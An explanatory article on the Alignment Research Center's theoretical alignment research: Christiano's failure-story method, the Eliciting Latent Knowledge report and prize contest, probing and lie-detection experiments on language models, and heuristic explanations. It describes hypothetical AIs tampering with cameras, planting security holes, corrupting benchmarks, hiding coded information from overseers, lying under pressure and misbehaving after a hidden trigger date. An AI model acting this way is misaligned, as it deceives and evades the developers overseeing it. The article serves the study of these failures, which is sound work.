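# The Alignment Research Center and Paul Christiano's theoretical research outside academic venues

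## Christiano's method: looking for failures on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that works, mostly through theory, on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano said that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. A system that does a job badly while trying to do it properly is still aligned by this definition. Christiano worries about a competent system working towards something else.

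Christiano founded ARC in 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, published that April, Christiano (2021) described it as a new non-profit that he was working on full time. He had already earned a doctorate at Berkeley in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how much a learner can infer from limited data, and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with helping to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. In his later method, Christiano first looks for ways a closely related technique could fail.

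In early 2022, ARC's research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*. ARC also housed ARC Evals, a team that tested what language models could do when acting on their own. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became an independent non-profit called METR. Christiano later led technical work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He still works for the government one day a week. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI.

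### Where such work appears

Research of this kind can be published in four kinds of venue, which differ mainly in who checks the work and when. The organisers of a machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML send each submission to several anonymous reviewers, who usually do not know the authors' names either. The reviewers score the submission and write criticisms, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The process takes months, and most submissions are rejected. Even a careful reviewer seldom reruns the experiments or checks every line of a long proof.

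Many machine-learning papers first appear as preprints on arXiv, an online repository. Its volunteer moderators check that a manuscript is recognisably scholarly and in the right subject category, but leave readers to judge whether it is correct. An organisation that publishes on its own site sets its own standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks colleagues to comment and thanks them by name, as it does with Geoffrey Irving and Jess Riedel in one recent post.

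LessWrong is a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum is a more restricted one where approved members post technical work that also appears on LessWrong. Neither has referees. Readers vote and comment after publication, and moderators "curate" posts they think deserve a wider audience. For example, three people read a draft of *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), the post in which Christiano set out how he works, and the published version drew 38 comments on LessWrong. Two readers objected that one sentence was misleading, and Christiano rewrote it. Another noticed that he had typed "empirical" where he meant "theoretical". The moderator Ben Pace curated the post and later reviewed it. This was real scrutiny, and it came faster than conference review would have, but nobody was obliged to give it and none of the critics could have blocked publication.

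### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

Most techniques for keeping an AI system aligned depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change with scale, none of which is firmly established. Christiano wanted a training method that would work whatever the answers turned out to be. He narrowed the goal to avoiding what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He took his standard from theoretical computer science, where an algorithm has to work even on the worst possible input. He therefore rejects a proposal as soon as someone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. He also rejects it if it is uncompetitive, since developers would choose something cheaper or more capable instead.

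Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might be aligned and trying to think of a story about how it fails. If he can't think of one, he makes the algorithm more concrete, which usually makes a failure easier to find. If he can, he fills in the story's details and discards it if it contradicts itself or something known about the world. If the story holds up, he goes back to designing an algorithm that can handle that failure.

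A commenter under the post expressed the loop in formal logic. The goal is to establish ∃A ∀w Safe(A, w), which means that some proposal A is safe in every plausible world w. Handling "some" and "every" together is hard, so the researcher picks any A and looks for a single w that breaks it. The researcher then adds that w to a list, finds a new A that is safe in every world on the list, and repeats. Each step involves only one of the two searches, because the list is short and finite. Programming-language researchers use the same technique to synthesise software from counterexamples.

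Christiano's first worked example is an AI that sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. They have people watch the predicted videos and judge how good each future looks, and they train a second model to predict those judgements. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video people would rate highest.

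In the failure story, the predictive model comes to predict the world more accurately than the people judging its videos can. Some plans gather influence in ways that the model predicts but a human viewer can't see, and that influence is enough to tamper with the cameras so that they show a fiction. A fiction can look better than any achievable future, so the search for the best-looking video settles on a plan that quietly acquires resources and uses them to fake one. Nobody programmed the system to deceive people, but it does so because it searches hard for plans that look good to viewers who can't foresee everything the model predicts.

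Christiano then refined the story by adding detail to test whether it was plausible. Perhaps the AI changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human would spot, and sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps it was asked to design a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. One can also specify the search procedure and how much of the budget goes to human ratings. Christiano did not know whether or when anything like this would happen, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. He found no contradiction in the story, which is enough under his method to conclude that plain human feedback fails in the worst case.

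In the next rounds, helper AIs could point out consequences that human judges miss, but the predictive model might contain information about off-camera events that no helper could extract. So Christiano considered searching only for models of the world that a human can understand, an idea he calls imitative generalisation. In his story of how this could fail, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data straight off the simulation, without ever learning how atoms relate to people or cameras. This story did contradict itself, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But the difficulty comes back if the atoms are replaced with concepts that are simpler but still alien to humans, and ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge took up the problem at roughly this point.

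Christiano's method depends on judging whether a story of failure is plausible. He counts a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't, and tests it by adding detail. But a story about the world never becomes fully precise, as a graph in an algorithms textbook is, so at some point he has to decide. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked in the comments how Christiano knew when a story was compelling enough to justify going back to look for a new algorithm. In a separate thread, under a draft of the newsletter's summary of the post, Shah offered a story that would rule out any proposal: the designers failed to consider some circumstance, the model had learned a rule that breaks down in it, and then the circumstance arose. Christiano answered that he starts from just such a story but then has to specify how the rule and the circumstance lead to people being killed.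 He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah accepted the answer but still doubted being able to apply the method. Pace, who otherwise admired the post, made a similar point in his later review, calling the standards for a plausible story and for a doomed algorithm judgement calls. They seem to be right. The two steps are easy to copy, but deciding when to stop depends on Christiano's own judgement, and a second researcher could follow the same steps and reject different proposals.

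### Why start with theory

This approach lets researchers propose and reject ideas quickly, because thinking of a single way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. They can also spend most of their time on toy cases, since an algorithm that works in the worst case has to work in those too. And an algorithm designed to work in a very wide range of imagined scenarios has a good chance of working even if its designer guesses wrong about what AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

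One commenter doubted the first two advantages, arguing that an algorithm that has to survive every plausible failure story gains little from quick tests against single stories, and that the usual trouble with toy problems is that their solutions don't work elsewhere. Christiano replied that the field was still a long way from any algorithm that passed even the toy cases, and that speed would help until it found one. He said the task would then be to explain why no failure story could exist.

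Many readers had a more basic complaint, that the stories are unrealistic because real neural networks do not simulate atoms or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano grants this, but he expects powerful models to take steps resembling deduction or physical modelling as part of a messier process, and he had not seen any alignment scheme that depended on that messiness to work. If a technique cannot handle simple cognition, he sees little reason to trust it with complicated cognition. This approach is reasonable but could fail, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Such a strategy might work in a laboratory even though it would look hopeless on paper.

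Others argued that alignment is an empirical matter that theory cannot settle. Christiano partly agreed. At best he hoped for convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, followed by years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure. Experiments would have to measure the quantities the arguments depended on, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much to train as an unaligned one or 101 times as much. He thought applied work would eventually exceed theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeded. He wanted both to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw "a good chance (50%?)" that no big theoretical insight was coming and that empirical work was all that mattered.

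Christiano's other estimate from 2021 was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. He based this on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. So even failure might be useful, by turning up a simple case in which misalignment looks inevitable. But he admits that worst-case alignment is a very imprecise problem compared with the ones in those fields.

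Another part of Christiano's reasoning drew the sharpest exchange under the post. He had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that developers should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts. A commenter found this bizarre, arguing that misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything and that nobody could yet sketch a system that would escape it. Christiano reworded the sentence but defended the intuition with an analogy, a malicious zip file that makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger when opened. He wrote that this may well happen without countermeasures, but it is so unlike what an unzipping program is for that good code ought to rule it out completely, however compression works. He added that a failure can be avoidable in this sense without being easy to avoid. The analogy explains why he thinks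 the worst case is worth attempting. It gives little support to a figure as high as 50%, because programmers know how to write a safe unzipping program and in 2021 nobody knew how to write an aligned AI.

Christiano's own precedent was cryptography, whose founders also began by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. Wei Dai, whom that history had made much more pessimistic, asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a practical system easily, and that systems get broken because people don't care enough about security to act. He said he might change his mind if he worked through cases where expert analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Such cases are the right test, because his method depends on people being able to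 think of the failure in advance.

### The position in 2026

In 2021, Christiano treated pen-and-paper work as the important first step, but he gave theory a smaller role by the time he returned to ARC. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents ARC's approach, which now centres on explaining how neural networks compute what they do, as the most promising single backup in case mainstream methods fail. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

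Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds and thinks well of all of it. Some researchers study how misalignment arises in training so that they can adjust the process and get models that generalise better. These efforts are likely to succeed or fail together, because very capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however the details are set up. Others build monitoring and controls, which stop working once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when an untrusted AI points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but may find it when nobody has a good response. If all of this fails, it will have given people more time, probably months or years, in which they would need some other approach.

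A commenter thought this estimate was too generous to existing methods, arguing that most alignment work is reinforcement learning in training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique developers deploy has a chance of scaling further. Christiano counts such work among the existing methods and gives it a better chance than the commenter does. He still thinks takeover could happen in the other 70–80% of cases, where existing methods would work, because developers could implement them poorly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and warned against reading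 the figures as precise.

With so little time, Christiano would not bet on learning much from waiting to see how present methods fail. He thinks a model that hacks into a company's servers to collect reward differs mainly in scale from one that tries to take over a government. He also thinks that his 2016 post on prosaic AI alignment, which guessed at what transformative AI would look like before the transformer architecture existed, describes 2026 well. If so, people can do some of the thinking in advance, as he had claimed in 2021. But he says that in the 2016 post he put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He now believes that such understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort going to the most promising attempts at something fundamentally new.

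## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report and its prizes

In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a system like the one in Christiano's camera example, which can predict more about the world than its cameras will show. They asked how developers could train such a system to tell them what the cameras miss. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, and thought it might contain much of the difficulty of alignment. ARC released the report as a public Google document in December 2021. In the accompanying post, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center offered to answer questions throughout December, however basic or confused.

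### A vault and its cameras

In the report's example, an AI operates a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the building's machinery does. Like the AI in Christiano's earlier example, the SmartVault's AI forecasts the footage that different actions would produce and searches for the actions whose footage people would rate highest. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the part that makes these forecasts the predictor.

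A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that stops the thief. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to use information the predictor already has. If a thief hacks the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will still show a diamond, something in its computation must reflect the hack. So the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject a plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

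The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot. People label what happened, and the developers train the reporter to match the labels. They hope the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

To show how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a case where the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so knowing some of the values makes it possible to calculate probabilities for the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter called the direct translator checks the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's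 variable to match. Another reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Write D(x) for the direct translator's answer in situation x, H(x) for the human simulator's and y(x) for the label. In every training situation the people are right, and the predictor understands what happened too, so D(x) = H(x) = y(x). Any loss ℓ computed from answers and labels is therefore the same for both:

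Σ ℓ(D(x), y(x)) = Σ ℓ(H(x), y(x)), summed over the training set.

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when tampering would fool a person, and the training set contains no such cases. Adding more questions of the same kind changes both reporters' scores equally. Labeling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

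Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI itself considers most probable. They suppose that an evaluator rewards answers matching its own best guess, and that its guesses are always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. An honest system could still emerge by luck, or because the training method favours it for some reason other than its answers. But if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal system is a simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the two reporters are a problem even without the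 alien concepts that worried ARC most.

Better labels provide only limited help. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways an onlooker would miss and then supply the true answers, but the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful onlooker. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people and would still miss an attack based on something only the predictor had learned. Christiano and his co-authors think such gaps are plausible because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, may produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow.

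### Three fixes and their counterexamples

If developers can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they have to look at how each one computes those answers. They can add a term to the training loss that penalises some structural feature of the reporter. Since the two reporters' losses are otherwise equal, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity, but it may stop favoring the direct translator as the predictor grows more complex. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, and its size depends only on that model. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but this dictionary may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor describes the room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step puts another layer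 between its variables and a question such as how many people are in the room. Eventually the dictionary becomes more complicated than the human model, and the penalty selects the human simulator.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer a question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up takes a lot of computation if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and most answers depend on many of them, and the human simulator's reasoning may be easy on every question in the training set. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are prohibitively hard, but the predictor could not make them either, so both reporters would fail. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could give the direct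 translator a lasting advantage in speed.

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If only one of two nearly identical break-ins leaves a visible trace, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, which ought to look suspicious. Keeping false answers consistent across a vast number of situations might take more work than telling the truth. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will pass the checks. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that such a reporter always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth, and people usually need a preference for simple explanations as well. The difficulty of passing the checks depends mainly on the human model, so for a large enough predictor, cheating would again take less computation than translating. They called this argument "very far from watertight".

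All three counterexamples depend on the assumption that honest translation can keep getting harder while the difficulty of imitating a person stays roughly fixed. This is plausible enough to defeat a proposal under ARC's worst-case rules. But it is a claim about the internals of large networks, and the report includes no measurements of it.

### What the report assumes and leaves undefined

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is limited to what it calls narrow ELK, meaning straightforward questions about concrete facts where the model's answer is clearly wrong and the model knows better. It requires a solution to use only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. Most of the report also assumes that people label the training data correctly and that the predictor does nothing more elaborate than inference in an unfamiliar model of the world. The report calls the sub-problem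 of matching that model to human concepts ontology identification, and leaves open whether it makes up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives three informal signs that a model knows a fact, rather than a definition of knowledge: the fact has observable effects, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks it, and the model gets a lower loss because of that feature. A predictor that forecasts the footage correctly by representing the fake diamond shows all three. The report argues that disputes over borderline cases can wait until some proposal works in the clear ones. This is reasonable for someone looking for counterexamples, who needs only one clear case, but it is less help to an experimenter, who has to establish what a particular model knows before testing whether a method can extract it.

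Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The contest

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win without solving the problem. A strategy earned $5,000 if it handled all the published counterexamples, so that ARC had to think of a new one. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising or took a new idea to break.

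ARC also gave $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano traced several early suggestions to two hopes: that more sensors or experiments would expose tampering, and that covert tampering would resemble the visible kind. The contest rules required strategies that would work when neither hope held, even if all the other awkward features in the published counterexamples were present at once.

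ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. In the first round, which covered 30 proposals submitted before 14 January, ARC awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. That money appears to be part of the $274,000, because the final total covers January and February and most of the first-round winners are on the final list. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible as a board member.

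The largest group of prize-winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than a human simulator's, which leave out whatever people would miss. ARC first replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. It gave prizes to entrants who prevented this by restricting the possible answers and checking their consistency. ARC then needed a subtler counterexample, in which the reporter invents details people can't check and uses them as a code. For example, it could make up events on the dark side of the moon, as long as nothing else in its story depended on them.

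Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for a proposal based on continuity, which would penalise abrupt changes in answers when the situation has barely changed. For example, in a series of thefts, the robber might put a screen showing false footage in front of the camera more quickly each time, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would then switch abruptly from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well, though hardly anything in the room had changed. ARC answered that small changes inside the predictor need not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that greatly alters the situation described.

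Other winners suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. Honesty might be easiest to learn at the start, and each step might then need only a small update to preserve it. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope, but objected that a predictor might begin to model the world in a completely new way. An honest reporter would then need to learn a whole new translation, and human simulation could be an easier way to handle the new part.

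Another group proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person would see. ARC described a compressor that first simulates the person and then encodes only what that person would believe. ARC conceded that this might not be computationally feasible.

ARC had a counterexample for every family of proposals it described, and these families covered about 90% of submissions. The hidden code and the compressor were weaker counterexamples than others because both required ARC to make a further pessimistic assumption about what could be done with little compute. ARC said that several entries contained ideas new to it, though most explored approaches it had already considered. The contest made the problem more precise and showed that many people working separately arrived at similar ideas, but it did not establish that ELK is impossible.

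One of the rejected ideas has since returned as a practical training method. Some entrants proposed training a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful human judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training data by the quality of the oversight behind it, then asks the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. ARC's 2022 objection still applies. The model may learn how each kind of label is produced, and no ideal evaluator produced any of the training data.

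### Experiments on language models

Experimenters have mostly studied ELK in language models, where they can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a signal of truth in the activations without telling the method which answers were true. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They then fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives a probability p that a statement is true. The probe minimises the average of

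[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared term in brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the other term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This did not mislead most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

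That suggests a model can represent an answer it does not give, but the method cannot specifically identify knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference between the two statements once the wording is accounted for, but that other features may be more prominent. A person's beliefs would also obey the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so a human simulator could pass this test, just as it could pass the consistency checks in ARC's report.

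Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing the choice between two reporters. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when it is "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions the model's output is correct, so a probe could learn to track either the output or the truth.

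Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on Bob's answers set the floor, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts set the ceiling. The best method, which used correct labels for the easy questions, recovered 89% of the gap when transferred from Alice's contexts to Bob's, and 75% when the questions also became harder. The unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, as its designers intended. A separate detector of unusual activations distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

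These results are encouraging because nothing in the training data forced the best probes to follow the truth. But the models already represented the truth in a form that a linear classifier could read, and a linear classifier is about the simplest possible translator. ARC's counterexamples apply when translation is more complicated than imitating a person.

More recent work looks at models that contradict what they appear to know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger language models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many of the most advanced models lied under pressure. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue.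 In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers raised honesty from 27% to 65% with generic fine-tuning. When asked separately whether they had lied, models detected their own lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

Fine-tuned lie detectors do much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. Training raised a detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones. A much larger model reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and without this training. The detectors' failure to generalize supports ARC's concern that good performance in training is weak evidence of which rule a system has learned. The prompting result is evidence against this concern,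 though only for statements whose truth the experimenters could check.

These experiments also face the problem of definition that ARC put off. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after another model reviewed them, partly because they could not always tell a lie from confusion. A model may also give a false explanation of its own answer because it has no access to the real cause. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 test models and verified that each held the belief it was hiding. In a post of the same name, they note that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. They found only limited evidence of the hidden belief in most of the seven earlier families of test models they surveyed.

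Eliciting even a verified hidden belief is easier than ARC's problem, because the experimenters know the truth and can state it in ordinary language. Mallen and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, since they would have had no correct answers for scoring a method on questions that human experts can't answer. These experiments can therefore show whether a model will reveal something people already understand, but they have not tested a predictor whose concepts people lack, which is the case where every proposal in ARC's contest failed.

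## Heuristic explanations and the attempt to beat sampling

Every proposal in ARC's contest tried to make a reporter honest without first working out why the predictor makes its forecasts. ARC then turned to that question. If developers knew that the SmartVault's predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there, they might notice when it made the same forecast for a different reason, such as a hacked camera. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires explanations that a computer can find and use, since nobody can read a network with billions of weights. ARC also thinks proof is too strict a standard for such networks, so it looks for heuristic explanations. These are arguments for why a computation behaves as it does, and they can be revised in light of later arguments.

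### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu started from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. To estimate the average of a product, take

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

until someone points out a correlation between X and Y, then add a term for it.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, are an example. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n gives an infinite total, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. But n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, and allowing for that doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter. Further corrections get smaller, and the total stays infinite.

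ARC's plan works only if there is always a correction to find. Its no-coincidence principle is that when a computation does something extremely unlikely according to a heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason. ARC's Michael Winer gives the example of a random reversible circuit that returns every input unchanged. Such a circuit shuffles the 2^N possible strings of N bits, so if it behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves them all in place is 1/(2^N)!. For three bits, that is 1 in 40,320. Anyone who found a large circuit like this would expect a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first.

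Neyman proposed a computational version in 2025. It concerns whether a reversible circuit on 3n bits has any input ending in n zeros that gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit should have about 2^n such inputs, so having none would be an enormous coincidence. Neyman conjectured that an efficient checker, given a short hint, could recognise every circuit that has none, while rejecting 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If P equalled NP, a computer could check the property efficiently without a hint. Nobody has refuted the conjecture, because a refutation would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. ARC still treats the broader principle as an assumption. In 2026 Christiano called it a philosophically bold bet but thought it very likely to be true.

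### The matching sampling principle

For its first few years, ARC had no benchmark for a good enough explanation. Neyman proposed one in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose developers build a detector C that labels the outputs of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and want to train M to reduce the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x. The usual way to measure an average is to try random inputs, but this fails when catastrophes are rare. Hilton (2025) pointed out in *Low probability estimation* that a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

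Knowing something about the model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. In Neyman's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random testing would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

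ARC's matching sampling principle generalises from such cases. Write M_θ(c, x) for a network with parameters θ, where c is a context and x a random input. The principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G may use only about as much computing time as running those samples would take. Neyman's first version left out the context c, so π could simply have contained the answer. Adding a random c prevents this because the explanation then has to help with many questions that nobody chose in advance.

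G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He illustrates it with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

If someone evaluates λ at 1,000 of these numbers and the values sum to 30, sampling extrapolates from the tested numbers to the rest and gives an estimate of 30/1,000 = 0.03. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Its initial estimate is zero, and each tested value changes only its own term in the average, so the new estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the values do behave like coin flips, the true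 average will typically be within about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of zero, which makes the mechanistic estimate about a thousand times more accurate than a sample of 1,000, which will typically be off by 0.03.

If λ had a hidden bias, though, the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero and be badly wrong. ARC claims that someone could then give the estimator an argument that accounts for the bias. Winer noted that the presumption of independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Strictly, the hypothesis limits the growth of the sum of λ to little more than the square root of the number of terms. This is weaker than full independence, but the estimate depends on a limit of this kind.

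Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes, because an estimator that only did that would need the computing time of about 10¹⁸ samples to detect one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. In some cases, no method can do much better than sampling. If a circuit's output depends on ten input bits in an effectively random way, the only way to find the average is to check all 1,024 combinations. But ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured computations, such as trained networks.

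ARC proposes to find the explanation by building it up alongside the network during training, using at most a constant multiple of the compute that training takes. Winer gives a reason for watching the training process rather than studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

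### A result for random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its main evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple function to each resulting number. The most common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues drew the weights at random, then estimated that particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

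The method describes the inputs by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. It then updates the cumulants layer by layer, without running any input through the network. The third and higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

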